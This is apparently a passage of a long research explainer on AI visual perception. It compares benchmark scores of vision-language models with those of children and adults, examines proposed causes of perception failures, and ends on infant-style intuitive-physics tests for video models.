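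Claude Opus 4.5, then Anthropic's leading model, did only slightly better than the guesser described above. The best model with downloadable weights, Alibaba's 235-billion-weight Qwen3-VL, scored 22.2%. A version with four billion weights scored 14.6%, so a nearly sixtyfold increase in size added less than eight percentage points. Reasoning in words before answering also helped only a little, raising the largest version's score from 19.5% to 22.2%.

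Scores vary widely between types of puzzle. On one kind of line-tracing puzzle, Gemini scored 83.3% and GPT-5.2 scored 55.6%, while eight of the other ten models scored zero. When counting stacked blocks, no model got much more than a fifth of the answers right, while the adults made no mistakes. Models did best when a rule was easy to put into words. Gemini and GPT-5.2 both solved 67.9% of the logic patterns, and ByteDance's Doubao 1.8 solved 70% of the rotation patterns. Each type has only about 18 questions on average, so a ten-point lead on a single type means little.

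People often solve a maze by drawing on it, so a model that has to answer in words might fail puzzles it could solve by drawing. Chen and colleagues therefore adapted 280 of the questions for models that produce images, and asked them to mark the solution on the picture. The best, Google's Nano Banana Pro, averaged 18.3%. None of the three image models they scored drew a correct path through any maze.

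### The comparison with children

The claim that models did worse than three-year-olds is based on much less data than the comparison with adults. Children took a version with only 20 questions and had a 45-minute lesson to finish it. There were 20 children in each of four age groups (3, 6, 10 and 12), all from one school. Most models scored well below the average three-year-old. Gemini 3 Pro was the only one consistently above that level, but it scored about 20 percentage points below the six-year-olds.

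Each of the 20 questions is worth five points, so the choice of questions can change a score considerably. If a model can solve half of all such puzzles, its score on a random set of 20 has a standard error of about 11 points. The children answered the same questions, which removes part of this uncertainty, but a different set could still have noticeably narrowed or widened the gap between Gemini and the six-year-olds. Chen and colleagues also warn that children from other schools or cultures might do better or worse.

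They also write that three-year-olds can solve such tasks "effortlessly", which goes beyond their results. Adults averaged only 77.8% on puzzles about unfolded cubes and 80% on finding identical figures, so three-year-olds are unlikely to find these easy. In the trial, however, most leading models did worse than small children on a short mixed set of puzzles. The weakest models were so far behind that a different set of questions would probably not have reversed the result.

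### From 50% to 90% in six months

Scores rose quickly after January, but many of the later ones come from models that could run code, usually Python. To find the odd figure in a grid, such a model can cut the picture into tiles and subtract one tile from another until a pair leaves a large difference. To solve a maze, it can mark the walls by colour and use a search program to find the way through. The model still has to understand the puzzle and choose a method, but it no longer has to find the answer by looking at the picture.

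Alibaba Cloud's launch post, *Qwen3.5*, reports that the model, released in February 2026, scored 43.3% without code and 52.3% with it. Qwen3.5 beat Gemini 3 Pro's 49.7% only with code, but the post lists the higher figure beside Gemini's, which makes Qwen3.5 look like the leader.

By June, LLM Stats (2026) listed 68.5% for Kimi K2.6, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, without making clear whether that run used tools. Moonshot launched its successor, Kimi K3, in July. The launch announcement (Kimi, 2026) contains scores for five models, all with Python and averaged over three runs. By November, a benchmark aggregator listed 95.4% for Kimi K3.1 Pro with Python and 82.0% for Alibaba's Qwen3.8 Max without it. These two figures are second-hand and deserve less weight than the others.

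| Score published | Model | Without tools (%) | With code (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 14.2 | – |
| January 2026 | GPT-5.2 | 34.4 | – |
| January 2026 | Gemini 3 Pro | 49.7 | – |
| February 2026 | Qwen3.5 | 43.3 | 52.3 |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8 | – | 81.2 |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.5 | – | 83.6 |
| July 2026 | Kimi K3 | – | 85.7 |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | – | 88.9 |
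| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | – | 90.5 |
| By November 2026 (aggregator) | Qwen3.8 Max | 82.0 | – |
| By November 2026 (aggregator) | Kimi K3.1 Pro | – | 95.4 |

If the figure for Qwen3.8 Max is right, Alibaba's models rose from 22.2% in January to 43.3% in February and 82.0% by November, all without tools, so code cannot explain the whole rise. It is harder to judge how much code helped the July models. Code added nine points for Qwen3.5, but on other visual tests it added between two and 23 points. Claude Fable 5 may therefore have scored close to 80% without code, or well below that.

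Kimi K3.1 Pro's score of 95.4% is above the adult average by the equivalent of five questions. That difference is too small to show that the model sees better than adults, who also couldn't use code. The best models probably now score higher than six-year-olds, at least when the models can use tools. Gemini 3 Pro was about 20 points behind the six-year-olds on the short version of the test, and the best models have since gained 40 points or more on the full version. This is an inference, because no child took the full test.

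### What the rise shows

Part of the improvement could come from training for this particular test. Chen and colleagues published their questions and code, and most of the pictures came from the internet. A model trained later in 2026 may have seen some of the puzzles together with their answers. Even if it hasn't, a developer who wants a better score can train it on thousands of similar mazes and block towers. This would be real learning, but it might not carry over to other visual tasks.

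Chen and colleagues collected 1,400 new puzzles in the style of BabyVision and used them to train a version of Qwen3-VL with eight billion weights. They used reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many answers and training makes the successful ones more likely. After about three days of training on eight processors, the model's score on BabyVision had risen from 13.1% to 17.9%. Its accuracy at completing two-dimensional patterns nearly doubled, from 23.3% to 45.0%. But its accuracy fell slightly on visual tracking, from 10.8% to 9.6%, and fell on rotation patterns from 40.0% to 26.7%. The researchers suggest that this kind of training mainly improves reasoning in words, which helps little with following a line.

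The experiment used a small model and 1,400 puzzles, so it is a weak test of what a large developer could do, but it makes it less likely that a little targeted practice produced the whole rise. Alibaba Cloud attributes Qwen3.5's gains over its predecessors mainly to reinforcement learning on a much wider range of harder tasks, and denies having optimised for particular benchmarks. Kimi describes K3.1 Pro as the existing K3 model with far more training of this kind, in hundreds of fields. If the aggregator's figure is correct, that extra training removed about two-thirds of K3's errors on BabyVision.

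BabyVision also has a possible conflict of interest. Five of its co-authors work at Moonshot and one at Alibaba, and both companies have used the benchmark to advertise their models. People who helped build a test are well placed to know what kind of training would raise scores on it. But the two highest scores in Moonshot's table belong to models from Anthropic and OpenAI, which have no co-authors on the paper, so inside knowledge can't explain the general rise in scores.

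Higher scores on other visual tests would be stronger evidence that the models' vision has improved, particularly if the questions were new. Results from such tests in 2026 are mixed.

### Mental rotation and matrix puzzles

LEVANTE-bench, published in June 2026, has a much firmer basis in data from children than BabyVision. Tan and colleagues used more than 300,000 answers from their 1,547 participants aged 5 to 12. The benchmark consists of six tasks from a set that psychologists had already checked for reliability:

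- In the vocabulary task, the child matches a word to one of four pictures.
- In sentence understanding, the child does the same with a whole sentence.
- The maths questions range from recognising numbers to fractions.
- The theory of mind task consists of short stories with questions about what the characters believe or feel.
- In matrix reasoning, pictures in a grid of three by three follow a pattern, and the child chooses which of four options belongs in the empty corner.
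- In mental rotation, the child sees a shape and has to decide which of two others is the same shape turned round. The wrong option is a mirror image.

Even the commercial models were weak at matrix reasoning, and all the models scored at about the chance level of 50% in mental rotation. The models did relatively well in vocabulary, sentence understanding and maths. GPT-5.3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro answered every maths question in the item-by-item comparison correctly.

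Mental rotation is difficult to do in words. A capital F lying on its back and a mirrored F lying on its back have the same parts, lengths and angles, and differ only in whether the arms sit towards the left or the right end of the stem. A description that omits this detail fits both. Tan and colleagues point out that special-purpose vision networks can solve mental rotation tasks well, so the problem is not inherent in neural networks.

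Within a task, models and children also struggled with different questions. In maths, children did worst on multiplication and fractions, while models did worst on counting objects in a picture. Children found flat shapes easier to rotate than solid ones, while models did better with solid shapes. In maths and sentence understanding, however, the smallest models' wrong answers resembled those of less able children, and larger models' answers resembled those of more able children.

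These scores do not describe the best models of late 2026. Tan and colleagues tested GPT-5.3, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash and a range of models with downloadable weights, the largest of which had 38 billion weights. None belongs to the generation that reached 80% to 90% on BabyVision in July. The largest version of Qwen3.5 they tested has 27 billion weights, while the version that scored 43.3% on BabyVision has 397 billion.

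The test conditions held the models back in other ways. The commercial models could write at most 2,048 tokens (fragments of words) per answer, including their reasoning, and the models with downloadable weights could write at most 1,024. On BabyVision, by contrast, models ran at their highest reasoning setting. Shrinking every image to 512 by 512 pixels may also have removed some detail from the matrix puzzles, which fit nine cells into one picture. Lost detail is less likely to explain the results on mental rotation, where the shapes are few and simple.

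Scores also depended on the wording of the prompt and the way answers were chosen. In preliminary trials, a model with eight billion weights solved 44.3% of the matrix puzzles with the basic prompt and 57.0% with the best one. On mental rotation, another small model improved from 48.2% to 62.7% when the researchers took the most common of five answers. The main study used neither improvement. Its near-chance results therefore show that ordinary models could not rotate shapes reliably in a plain setting, but not what the strongest models could do with code and more time to reason.

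### What remains hard

ZeroBench is a set of 100 very difficult visual questions, written in 2025 so that every model then available would fail them. They were not written for children. In scores that Alibaba Cloud published in February 2026, Qwen3.5 scored 12%, Gemini 3 Pro 10%, GPT-5.2 9% and Claude Opus 4.5 3%. Qwen3.5 scored only 41% on the easier questions made by breaking down the main ones. The July figures from Kimi were higher.

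| Model | ZeroBench without code (%) | ZeroBench with code (%) | PerceptionBench (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 23 | 46 | 57.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 17 | 35 | 59.7 |
| Kimi K3 | 23 | 41 | 58.5 |
| GPT-5.5 | 22 | 41 | 55.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 17 | 34 | 47.2 |

The July ZeroBench scores are generous, because a question counts as solved if the model gets it right in at least one of five attempts. The February scores may have followed a stricter rule, so part of the apparent progress may come from the scoring. Using code roughly doubled every model's score. This suggests that the models often understand the task, and that many of their failures come from measuring, counting or reading small details, which a program can help with.

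PerceptionBench is Moonshot's own test of the most basic visual skills, which it calls "atomic" visual perception. Moonshot listed no use of code in running it. The five models that scored between 81% and 91% on BabyVision scored between 47% and 60% on this test. The lack of code probably explains some of the difference. The choice of questions may explain more, since a developer building a test for internal use has good reason to include what its models get wrong. Without a score for people, we can't tell whether a child would do better than 60%. The results do show that a high score on BabyVision doesn't guarantee accurate perception in general.

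Elorian's *Introducing Humanity's Sixth Sense (HSS)* (2026), published in October, presents a newer benchmark that the company built with Scale AI. It uses photographs and paintings of ordinary scenes to test for things that people understand without conscious effort. In one question, models see a long shelf of law journals and must say whether two more white books would fit. The books would fit in the existing gaps, but GPT-6 Astra, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Opus 5.5 each answered on all three attempts that there was too little space. In another, horses are pulling a plough, and models must say whether the chains are bearing its weight. The chains are taut, but all three models called them slack every time.

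A child who has put books on a shelf could probably answer the first question. Others require adult knowledge, such as whether the people around an aircraft with open access panels are visitors or crew. At least one has a disputable answer. The answer marked correct is that a traveller in a painted landscape entered from the bottom edge of the frame, while all three models said the lower left side. The examples show that in October 2026 three leading models could still be consistently wrong about something plainly visible, but they don't show how common such failures are, because Elorian chose them for the models' failures.

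Models have become much better at other spatial tasks. In Andon Labs' *Blueprint-Bench 2*, a model looks at about 20 photographs of the inside of a flat and draws a floor plan showing the rooms, their connections and their relative sizes. It does this for 50 flats in turn and can keep notes on what worked. On a scale where a random plan gets 0 and a perfect one 1, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon scored 0.586, the same as the human result. Neither is close to perfect, but drawing a plan from photographs requires much more spatial reasoning than most BabyVision puzzles, so Gemini's score is hard to reconcile with a general inability to reason about space.

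Gemini 4 Carbon also leads a test of scientific images, which does not involve children but shows how well models can do with tools. In Artificial Analysis' *VIALS-AA* (2026), published in November, models answered 161 questions about the evidence in these images, three times each, and could run code and use tools to inspect them. Gemini 4 Carbon scored 64%. Using tools more often did not reliably improve scores. Claude Sonnet 5.5 used its tools 3.6 times as often per question as GPT-6.1 Sol, yet scored 60% to GPT-6.1 Sol's 59%, and Artificial Analysis found that models often gave wrong answers even after inspecting an image at length.

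## Why do models miss what is plainly visible in an image?

A vision-language model can overlook a gap in a line because information about the gap is lost before it reaches the part of the model that writes the answer, or because the information arrives there but has no effect. Experiments since 2024 have found both, and the second seems to be common. Researchers have tested four proposed causes by changing the model or the picture and checking whether the answers improved: encoders trained on captions, a language part that doesn't use visual information, expectations that override the image, and confusion between the features of several objects. BabyVision proposes a fifth cause, that models lose shapes and paths by putting them into words. This explanation began as an interpretation of wrong answers, and later experiments support only part of it.

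### From pixels to tokens

For example, a model given an image of 512 by 512 pixels first cuts it into 1,024 patches of 16 by 16 pixels. Each patch has 256 pixels with three colour values each. The vision encoder, usually a transformer, turns every patch into a list of about a thousand numbers, and its layers let the patches influence each other. A small network called the projector then merges each block of four neighbouring patches and converts the result into the format that the language part uses. This leaves 256 tokens, each a list of numbers covering an area of 32 by 32 pixels. The language part processes these tokens together with the question and writes its answer one fragment at a time, and it can draw on all 256 image tokens again for each fragment.

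Suppose the image contains a black line two pixels thick with a gap two pixels long. The gap consists of four white pixels, 1.6% of a patch and 0.4% of the area a token covers. If the software had shrunk the picture from 2,048 pixels across to 512, a two-pixel gap in the original would be half a pixel long. It would appear only as a paler spot in the line, and no later step could restore the gap.

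A gap that remains after resizing can still be lost in the encoder. A list of a thousand numbers can represent the gap, but training determines whether four white pixels noticeably change that list. If the gap lies across the border between two patches, each patch contains a line that stops one pixel short of the edge, and the encoder has to combine the two to register a gap. Even if the tokens reflect the gap, the language part may still generate an answer that the line is continuous.

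### Encoders trained on captions

Many vision-language models use an encoder like CLIP, which learned by matching images to their captions. Training moves the numbers that represent an image closer to those for its own caption and away from those for other captions. A caption such as "a dog on a lawn" fits the picture whichever way the dog is facing, so this training does little to make the encoder record the direction.

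In *Eyes Wide Shut?*, Tong and colleagues (2024) searched two large image collections for pairs that CLIP encoded almost identically (a similarity above 0.95, where 1 means the same) but that DINOv2, an encoder trained on images alone, encoded differently (below 0.6). They wrote a simple question about the visible difference in each pair, such as whether a dog faces left or right. The test has 150 pairs, and a model gets credit for a pair only if it answers correctly for both pictures, so guessing would score about 25%. People answered 95.7% of the questions correctly, while every model except GPT-4V and Gemini scored below 25%. An encoder that barely distinguishes the two pictures would explain scores below chance, because the model would tend to give the same answer for both and get only one right.

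The team then changed the encoder. LLaVA, an openly available model built on CLIP, scored 5.5%. When 75% of its visual input came from DINOv2 instead, it scored 18.7%, but its score for following instructions fell from 81.8 to 75.8. Alternating tokens from the two encoders raised the score to 16.7% without that drop. Raising the resolution from 224 to 336 pixels, which increases the number of tokens from 256 to 576, raised the score only to 6.0%.

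This is direct evidence that the encoder caused some of the failures, but it was not the only cause. A newer version, LLaVA-1.5, still used CLIP but had different training data and a newer language model. It scored 24.7%, a bigger improvement than any change of encoder had produced, and adding DINOv2 then raised the score by only 3.3 points. Tong and colleagues chose the pairs because CLIP confused them, so the test can't measure what share of ordinary mistakes begins in the encoder.

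Developers have since begun to train the encoder and the language model together. Kimi Team's *Kimi K2.5* (2026) describes an encoder that started from SigLIP, a relative of CLIP, and was then trained jointly with the language model on about 15 trillion tokens of text and images. In a preliminary experiment, the team kept the total amount of visual data fixed and varied when it was introduced. A model trained on 10% visual data from the start scored 43.8 on visual reasoning, while one given visual data only in the last fifth of training, when it made up 50% of the mix, scored 39.0. Early mixing helps somewhat, but the experiment does not show whether an encoder trained from scratch with the language model would do better.

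Another remedy is to change what the model has to predict. *PixelBench* (2026) notes that models are usually trained to predict text, whatever the picture contains, and explores training a model to reproduce the image itself as a grid of numbered colours. Four white pixels would then change the correct answer, whereas they rarely change a caption.

### Visual information that the answer ignores

Researchers can test a model's image encoder without using its language part. *Hidden in plain sight* (Fu, Bonnen and colleagues, 2025) includes a task in which a model sees a marked point on one object and has to choose the matching point on another from four labelled A to D. A direct readout compares the encoder's numbers for the marked point with its numbers for each of the four options and picks the most similar. On tasks like this, and on judging depth, direct readouts did far better than the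 complete models, whose accuracy often dropped almost to chance.

*Hidden in plain sight* tested three explanations. Readouts from every layer were about as accurate as those from the encoder, so the visual information had not degraded on its way through the model. Tuning the prompt helped only a little. Retraining the encoder, the projector and the language part separately showed that the language part had the most room for improvement, according to the paper's project page. The models' answers also resembled those they gave without any image. The retraining result is only suggestive, because the language part usually has many more weights than the other two and can therefore learn more from the same training.

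Later interventions were narrower. Attention heads are the parallel units in each transformer layer that determine how strongly tokens influence each other. In *Seen but Unsaid* (2026), retraining only the weights that direct the attention of certain heads raised point-matching accuracy by 25 to 28 percentage points. Retraining other, comparable heads helped less, and the gain from the first set carried over to other tests, so practice alone is unlikely to explain it.

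Zou and Marttinen (2026), in *Seeing Depth but Choosing Cues in Vision-Language Models*, tested models on scenes where the usual clues to distance mislead, such as when the farther object looks bigger. The models' judgements shifted towards the misleading clue, but Zou and Marttinen could still decode the correct order from the models' internal numbers, even when the answer was wrong. They corrected some answers by strengthening that signal, without changing any weights. Liu et al. (2026), in *Seeing but Not Believing*, also improved accuracy without training, in four families of models, by highlighting the image regions that the models' deeper layers already attended to.

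Visual information seems to affect the answer only late in processing. Zhou, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models*, could read the evidence for the right answer from the middle layers of three models, but when they swapped internal states between runs, only swaps in the late layers changed the output. *Visual Representations inside the Language Model* (2025) reports that information for separating objects from their surroundings builds up over the first two-thirds of the model's language layers and then drops steeply. The layers that most influence the answer may therefore not be the ones that represent the scene best.

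These comparisons have limits. A readout often has an easier task than the model, because the researchers tell it which points to compare, while the model has to find the labels first. A successful readout shows that the information is there, but the information may also be there when a readout fails, as *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* (2026) warns after testing 14 encoders. Researchers also need access to a model's internal numbers, so the evidence comes from openly available models, and the leading commercial ones may differ.

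### Expectations that override the image

A model that has often read that dogs have four legs may answer "four" without counting. Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Language Models are Biased*, tested this with pictures of familiar things they had altered, such as birds with three legs, mammals with five, an Adidas logo with an extra stripe and game boards with missing rows. Five leading models of the time, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o3, answered every question about the unaltered pictures correctly. On the altered ones, the models averaged 17.05%, and 75.70% of their answers would have been correct for the familiar version. They counted the legs of the altered animals correctly only 2.12% of the time. People working under a time limit scored between about 45% and 96%.

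A simple classifier using the output of vision encoders was right 95.26% of the time, so poor encoding doesn't explain the errors about legs. Two interventions suggest that expectations contribute to models' mistakes. Writing the subject's name on the picture, such as "Adidas" above a four-striped logo, lowered accuracy by another two to six points. Removing the background raised accuracy to 38.14% and cut the share of expected answers to 35.12%. But correct answers replaced only about half of the lost expected answers, and other mistakes replaced the rest. Removing the background also removes clutter, so some of the benefit may be unrelated to expectations.

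The expectations do not have to come from text, either. Vo and colleagues drew grids in which the number of dots or strokes followed a regular pattern except in one cell. No model could have known these grids in advance, yet accuracy was only 22.44%, and over half of the wrong answers fitted the surrounding pattern. *Do VLMs Perceive or Recall?* (2026) describes a similar problem with optical illusions, where many models kept the same answer even after the image was changed to reverse the correct one. The paper suggests several reasons, including low resolution and training that never compares altered versions of a picture, but it infers these from the errors.

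### Several objects at once

Some failures appear only when a picture contains several objects. Campbell, Rane and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Limits of Vision Language Models*, attribute them to the binding problem, the difficulty of keeping track of which features belong to which object. With eight colours and eight shapes, a network could have a separate code for each of the 64 combinations or combine 16 shared codes. Shared codes are more efficient and make new combinations easier to handle. But if a network registers only "red, green, square, circle", it can't tell a red square and a green circle from a green square and a red circle. People also make such mistakes when they have to answer quickly, but with more time they avoid them by attending to one object after another.

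Campbell and colleagues asked four models to find a target among up to 50 other objects. The models always found a green circle among red circles. When the target was a green L among red Ls and green Ts, accuracy was about 90% with five objects and fell substantially as the number grew. In these searches, adding objects therefore caused errors only when the target shared its colour with some objects and its shape with others. Shared features also affected counting, where accuracy dropped sharply from six objects upwards, but less so when each object had its own colour and shape.

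The team then showed models pairs of coloured shapes, either all in one image or in separate images. The models had to find the pair whose shapes were related in the same way as those in a first pair, for example "same shape, different colour". Using separate images raised GPT-4V's accuracy on this task from 91% to 99%, and its accuracy at listing every feature from 85% to 100%. This supports the binding explanation, though separate images may also have helped by giving each object more tokens. Gemini Ultra 1.5 improved only from 56% to 60%, even though it listed every feature correctly in both conditions, so its main difficulty must have been comparing the pairs.

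Assouel, Campbell and Webb (2025) found in *Visual symbolic mechanisms* that models keep objects apart internally by using each object's position as a kind of index to its features. They traced binding errors to failures of this mechanism. *Formalizing the Binding Problem* (2026) describes models as still markedly worse than people in cluttered scenes where objects share features.

### Do shapes and paths get lost in words?

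Chen and colleagues attribute the failures on BabyVision to a "verbalization bottleneck". In their view, models translate an image into language before reasoning about it, and lose whatever language can't express. Language can convey that a red car is on a road, but not the exact curve of a boundary. They attribute four kinds of failure to this bottleneck: missing small details, losing track of a line, misjudging three-dimensional structures and overlooking visual rules.

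In their line-tracing example, the puzzle with the three coloured bins, Gemini 3 Pro swapped two of the destinations. It described the cup's line as running left, down along the outermost path, along the bottom and up to the wrong bin. Chen and colleagues conclude that it switched lines because it had turned a continuous curve into a series of instructions. In another puzzle, Gemini reduced a block structure to columns of height 4, 4, 3 and 2 and picked the wrong side view.

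These examples don't establish the explanation. Gemini could have written the same text if its encoder had blurred the crossing, or if it had guessed the bin first and then made up a route. A model's written explanation may not reflect how it reached its answer. Strictly speaking, the image never becomes words, since its tokens remain available while the model writes.

Other BabyVision results are mixed evidence for Chen and colleagues' account. Gemini solved most puzzles of one line-tracing type with written answers, so information about paths is not always lost. Image generators failed every maze even though they did not have to describe a route. Visual tracking performance fell slightly after extra training in reasoning, which fits the account, but the drop amounts to about one puzzle.

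*VLMs Need Words* (Shahgir, Chen and colleagues, 2026) provides a much more direct test. A model had to match an item in one image to one of four in another. The items were shapes or points on objects, and only some had names. The shapes were either common ones, such as stars, or randomly generated squiggles. The points were either named parts, such as a bicycle pedal, or unnamed places, such as the joint between two tubes of the frame. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for a version of Qwen3-VL with eight billion weights. Guessing would score 25%.

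| Items to match | Immediate answer | After reasoning in words | Direct readout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common shapes | 99.7 | 99.9 | 100 |
| Squiggles | 57.1 | 37.7 | 86.1 |
| Named points | 53.8 | 65.3 | 68.6 |
| Unnamed points | 40.3 | 47.9 | 61.6 |
| Famous faces | 83.9 | 85.2 | 92.8 |
| Unknown faces | 65.7 | 63.8 | 74.1 |

The squiggles are the best evidence for Chen and colleagues' view. Reasoning in words lowered the model's score by 19.4 points, apparently because it compared unreliable descriptions instead of shapes. But reasoning helped even with unnamed points, and it slightly improved the results of two Gemma models on squiggles. The model's immediate answers, given without any written reasoning, were still 29 points worse than the readout, so much of the loss happened before the model wrote anything.

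Shahgir and colleagues converted the model's internal numbers for each shape into the nearest word. For a star, the word changed from "triangle" to "pointed" to "star" over successive layers, while squiggles produced no distinctive words. Familiarity could explain part of this difference, since stars appear in training data far more often than any particular squiggle.

When the team taught the model made-up names for squiggles, it got better at matching them. Training it directly on the matching task helped more, although the shapes then produced fewer distinctive words inside the model. Both kinds of training also made the shapes more familiar, so the results don't fully separate the effect of names from the effect of practice. They do show that the same kind of model can learn to compare shapes without naming them. Chen and colleagues suggest that progress may require new designs that preserve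 visual information throughout, but the reliance on names looks more like a result of training than a limit of the design.

### What cropping and measuring can repair

A model that can run code can crop the image around the broken line and enlarge the crop. If it enlarges a square of 128 by 128 pixels to 512 by 512, that area gets 256 tokens instead of 16. The gap then covers 64 pixels instead of four, which could be a quarter of a patch instead of 1.6%.

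If the crop comes from the same 512-pixel picture, enlarging it adds no information. If enlarging it still helps the model, the detail must have been in the pixels already, and either the encoder or the language part failed to use it. If the crop comes from a larger original, it may restore detail that the first resizing removed. Successful cropping therefore doesn't identify a single cause unless the researcher knows the resolution the model first received.

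Measuring by code goes further, because the program reads the pixel values from the file, bypassing the encoder. Kimi Team describe a model that turns an image into pure black and white and counts pixels to estimate an object's size. A program could find the gap in the broken line by following the black pixels until they stop, so a correct answer would not show that the model had perceived the gap.

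How much code helps depends on the task. In Kimi's July results, Python roughly doubled the scores on ZeroBench but added only 1.6 to 5.3 points on MMMU-Pro, a test of university-level questions with images. Part of the difference comes from the higher starting scores on MMMU-Pro, which leave less room to improve. The difference also fits the idea that code mainly makes up for imprecise perception and helps less when a question depends on knowledge.

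When Vo and colleagues gave OpenAI's o4-mini tools to use on their altered pictures, it used them for only 29.66% of the questions, and its accuracy rose only from 23.18% to 25.08%. A model may not use a tool to check the number of legs if it is already biased towards answering four.

Enlarging an image can be the wrong remedy. *SemVink* (2025) examines pictures whose overall arrangement forms a hidden word or object, which people can find by squinting or stepping back. Models recognised the hidden content when the picture produced a run of only 6 or 10 consecutive tokens with repetitive information, but not when the run was 666 tokens long. Shrinking the picture removed distracting detail and made the large shape easier to detect, so a model needs a way to choose between enlarging an image and shrinking it.

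Cropping and enlarging are a simple way of reasoning with intermediate images, because the model receives each new picture and continues from there. Chen and colleagues hope models will go further and sketch their own steps, such as a route through a maze. They saw early signs in Google's Nano Banana Pro and OpenAI's video generator Sora 2, which drew routes on the puzzles but made noticeable errors. So far, the evidence is much better for images that models edit with code than for images they draw themselves.

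## Do models expect objects to behave as infants do?

The tests described so far used still pictures. Moving scenes also test whether a viewer knows how objects will behave, for example that a ball still exists after it rolls behind a sofa and that it won't pass through the wall. Infants seem to expect this within a few months of birth. Some video models do very well on a simple version of the infant test. On longer and more realistic clips, models from 2025 scored barely above chance, while adults were almost always right. Later experiments suggest that a model can do well on the simple version without keeping track of hidden objects.

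### What infants expect

Infants can't answer questions, so psychologists show them impossible events and time how long they look, a method called violation of expectation. As in the looking tests of infants' categories, the infant usually gets used to one event first. The researchers then show a possible and an impossible version of it that are otherwise as similar as they can make them. If infants look longer at the impossible version, the researchers infer that it violated their expectations.

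*Investigating the social environment of the A‐not‐B search task* describes a well-known experiment by the psychologist Renée Baillargeon, in which infants as young as 3.5 months looked longer when a drawbridge seemed to swing through a hidden object that should have stopped it. According to the research summary in *Training Object Permanence in World Models* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026), infants notice within their first six months when one solid thing passes through another. At eight months, they look longer when someone retrieves an object from the wrong one of two hiding places.

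Yet infants start to reach for hidden objects only at around 8 to 10 months. Nine-month-olds who have found a toy in one place often keep searching there after seeing someone hide it in another. One explanation is that searching requires infants to coordinate what they know with how they move, so they have the knowledge before they can act on it. The other is that looking times lead researchers to overestimate what infants know.

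Dunn and Bremner (2016), in *Investigating looking and social looking measures as an index of infant violation of expectation*, found some support for the second explanation. Six-month-olds looked longer when the experimenters secretly swapped an object for a different one, but they also looked longer at an object that was merely new, so looking time alone couldn't separate the two. The secret swap also produced more "social looking", in which infants turn to another person, so they may have noticed that something was wrong. A study of pupil size, *Pupillometric VoE paradigm reveals that 18- but not 10-month-olds spontaneously represent occluded objects*, found evidence of object permanence at a much later age than most looking-time studies do.

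### From looking time to prediction error

For a video model, researchers measure prediction error instead of looking time. V-JEPA, a model from Meta, combines a video encoder with a predictor. During training, the software hides large parts of a clip, and the predictor uses the visible parts to estimate the encoder's numbers for the hidden ones. It does not have to reproduce the pixels, so it can ignore unpredictable detail such as the flicker of leaves. The design follows a proposal by LeCun for how machines could learn about the world.

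Garrido, Ballas and colleagues (2025), in *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos*, tested V-JEPA without any further training. The model receives the first few frames of a short window, usually 16 frames, and predicts the encoder's numbers for the rest. The software then runs the real frames through the encoder and compares:

surprise = average of |predicted number − actual number|

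The window slides along the clip two frames at a time, and the clip's score is the average error over all windows. "Surprise" here means only this error.

IntPhys 2, a test that Meta released in 2025, shows why one pair of clips isn't enough. One of its scenes has four clips of a silver ball rolling down a path that may have a brick on it. The error scores below are invented.

| Clip | Possible? | Model A | Model B |
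|---|---|---|---|
| Brick, ball changes course | Yes | 0.52 | 0.54 |
| Brick, ball rolls straight on | No | 0.55 | 0.50 |
| No brick, ball rolls straight on | Yes | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| No brick, ball changes course | No | 0.54 | 0.54 |

Model A has the larger error on the impossible clip both with and without the brick, so it gets both pairs right. Model B has the larger error on the clip where the object changes direction, whether or not the brick is there. It gets the second pair right and the first one wrong, so its accuracy is 50%, which is chance. If the test used only the second pair, the two models would get the same score.

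Impossible clips produce only slightly larger prediction errors than possible ones. In Garrido and colleagues' tests of object permanence, the average error was about 0.57 for impossible clips and 0.56 for possible ones. Errors varied more than that among possible clips, because some scenes are harder to predict than others. This is why the method works much better on matched pairs than on single clips.

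### V-JEPA's results

V-JEPA picked the impossible clip in 98% of pairs on the original IntPhys, which consists of simple computer animations. It scored 66% on GRASP, a set of animations that covers more physical principles, and 62% on InfLevel, which uses films of real objects. VideoMAEv2, which predicts pixels, did only slightly better than untrained networks. So did two vision-language models, Qwen2-VL and Gemini 1.5 Pro, but they were tested differently, by being asked which of two clips was impossible. Gemini chose neither clip in 10% to 15% of cases, which counted as errors.

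The results also varied by principle. A smaller V-JEPA scored 86% on object permanence in IntPhys and 98% in GRASP on support, which means expecting things to fall when nothing holds them up. It did no better than untrained networks on solidity and collisions, although solidity is among the first things that infants seem to expect. For each principle, Garrido and colleagues also tried different numbers of frames for the model to see before predicting, and reported the best result. Infants don't have this advantage, because they aren't told which principle an experiment tests. With one fixed number of frames, V-JEPA's accuracy fell a little but stayed above chance.

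The main training collection contained about 15 years of video, mostly tutorials on tasks such as cooking. When trained on only 128 hours of it, V-JEPA still scored above 70% on every principle in IntPhys. Garrido and colleagues conclude that a learner doesn't need built-in "core knowledge" of objects, which some psychologists believe infants are born with. The experiment shows that a network can acquire expectations about objects from video alone, but not that infants acquire them that way. The model also got much more training than 128 hours suggests. The team kept the total at the equivalent of 30 years of video, so the model went through those 128 hours about 2,000 times.

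### Harder scenes

Bordes, Garrido and colleagues (2025) made a harder test, *IntPhys 2*, because V-JEPA had nearly solved the first one. The new clips have realistic lighting and backgrounds, objects stay out of sight for longer, and in many clips the camera moves. The clips test permanence, solidity, continuous movement and whether objects keep their shape and structure. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

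| | IntPhys | IntPhys 2, main set | IntPhys 2, held-out set |
|---|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA | 98.3 | 53.8 | 54.7 |
| V-JEPA 2 | 87.2 | 57.5 | 56.4 |
| Cosmos-4B | 85.4 | 49.4 | 48.8 |
| VideoMAEv2 | 59.4 | 53.8 | 53.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 56.4 | 55.6 | 56.1 |
| GPT-4o | – | 53.8 | 53.2 |
| People | – | 96.4 | 92.4 |

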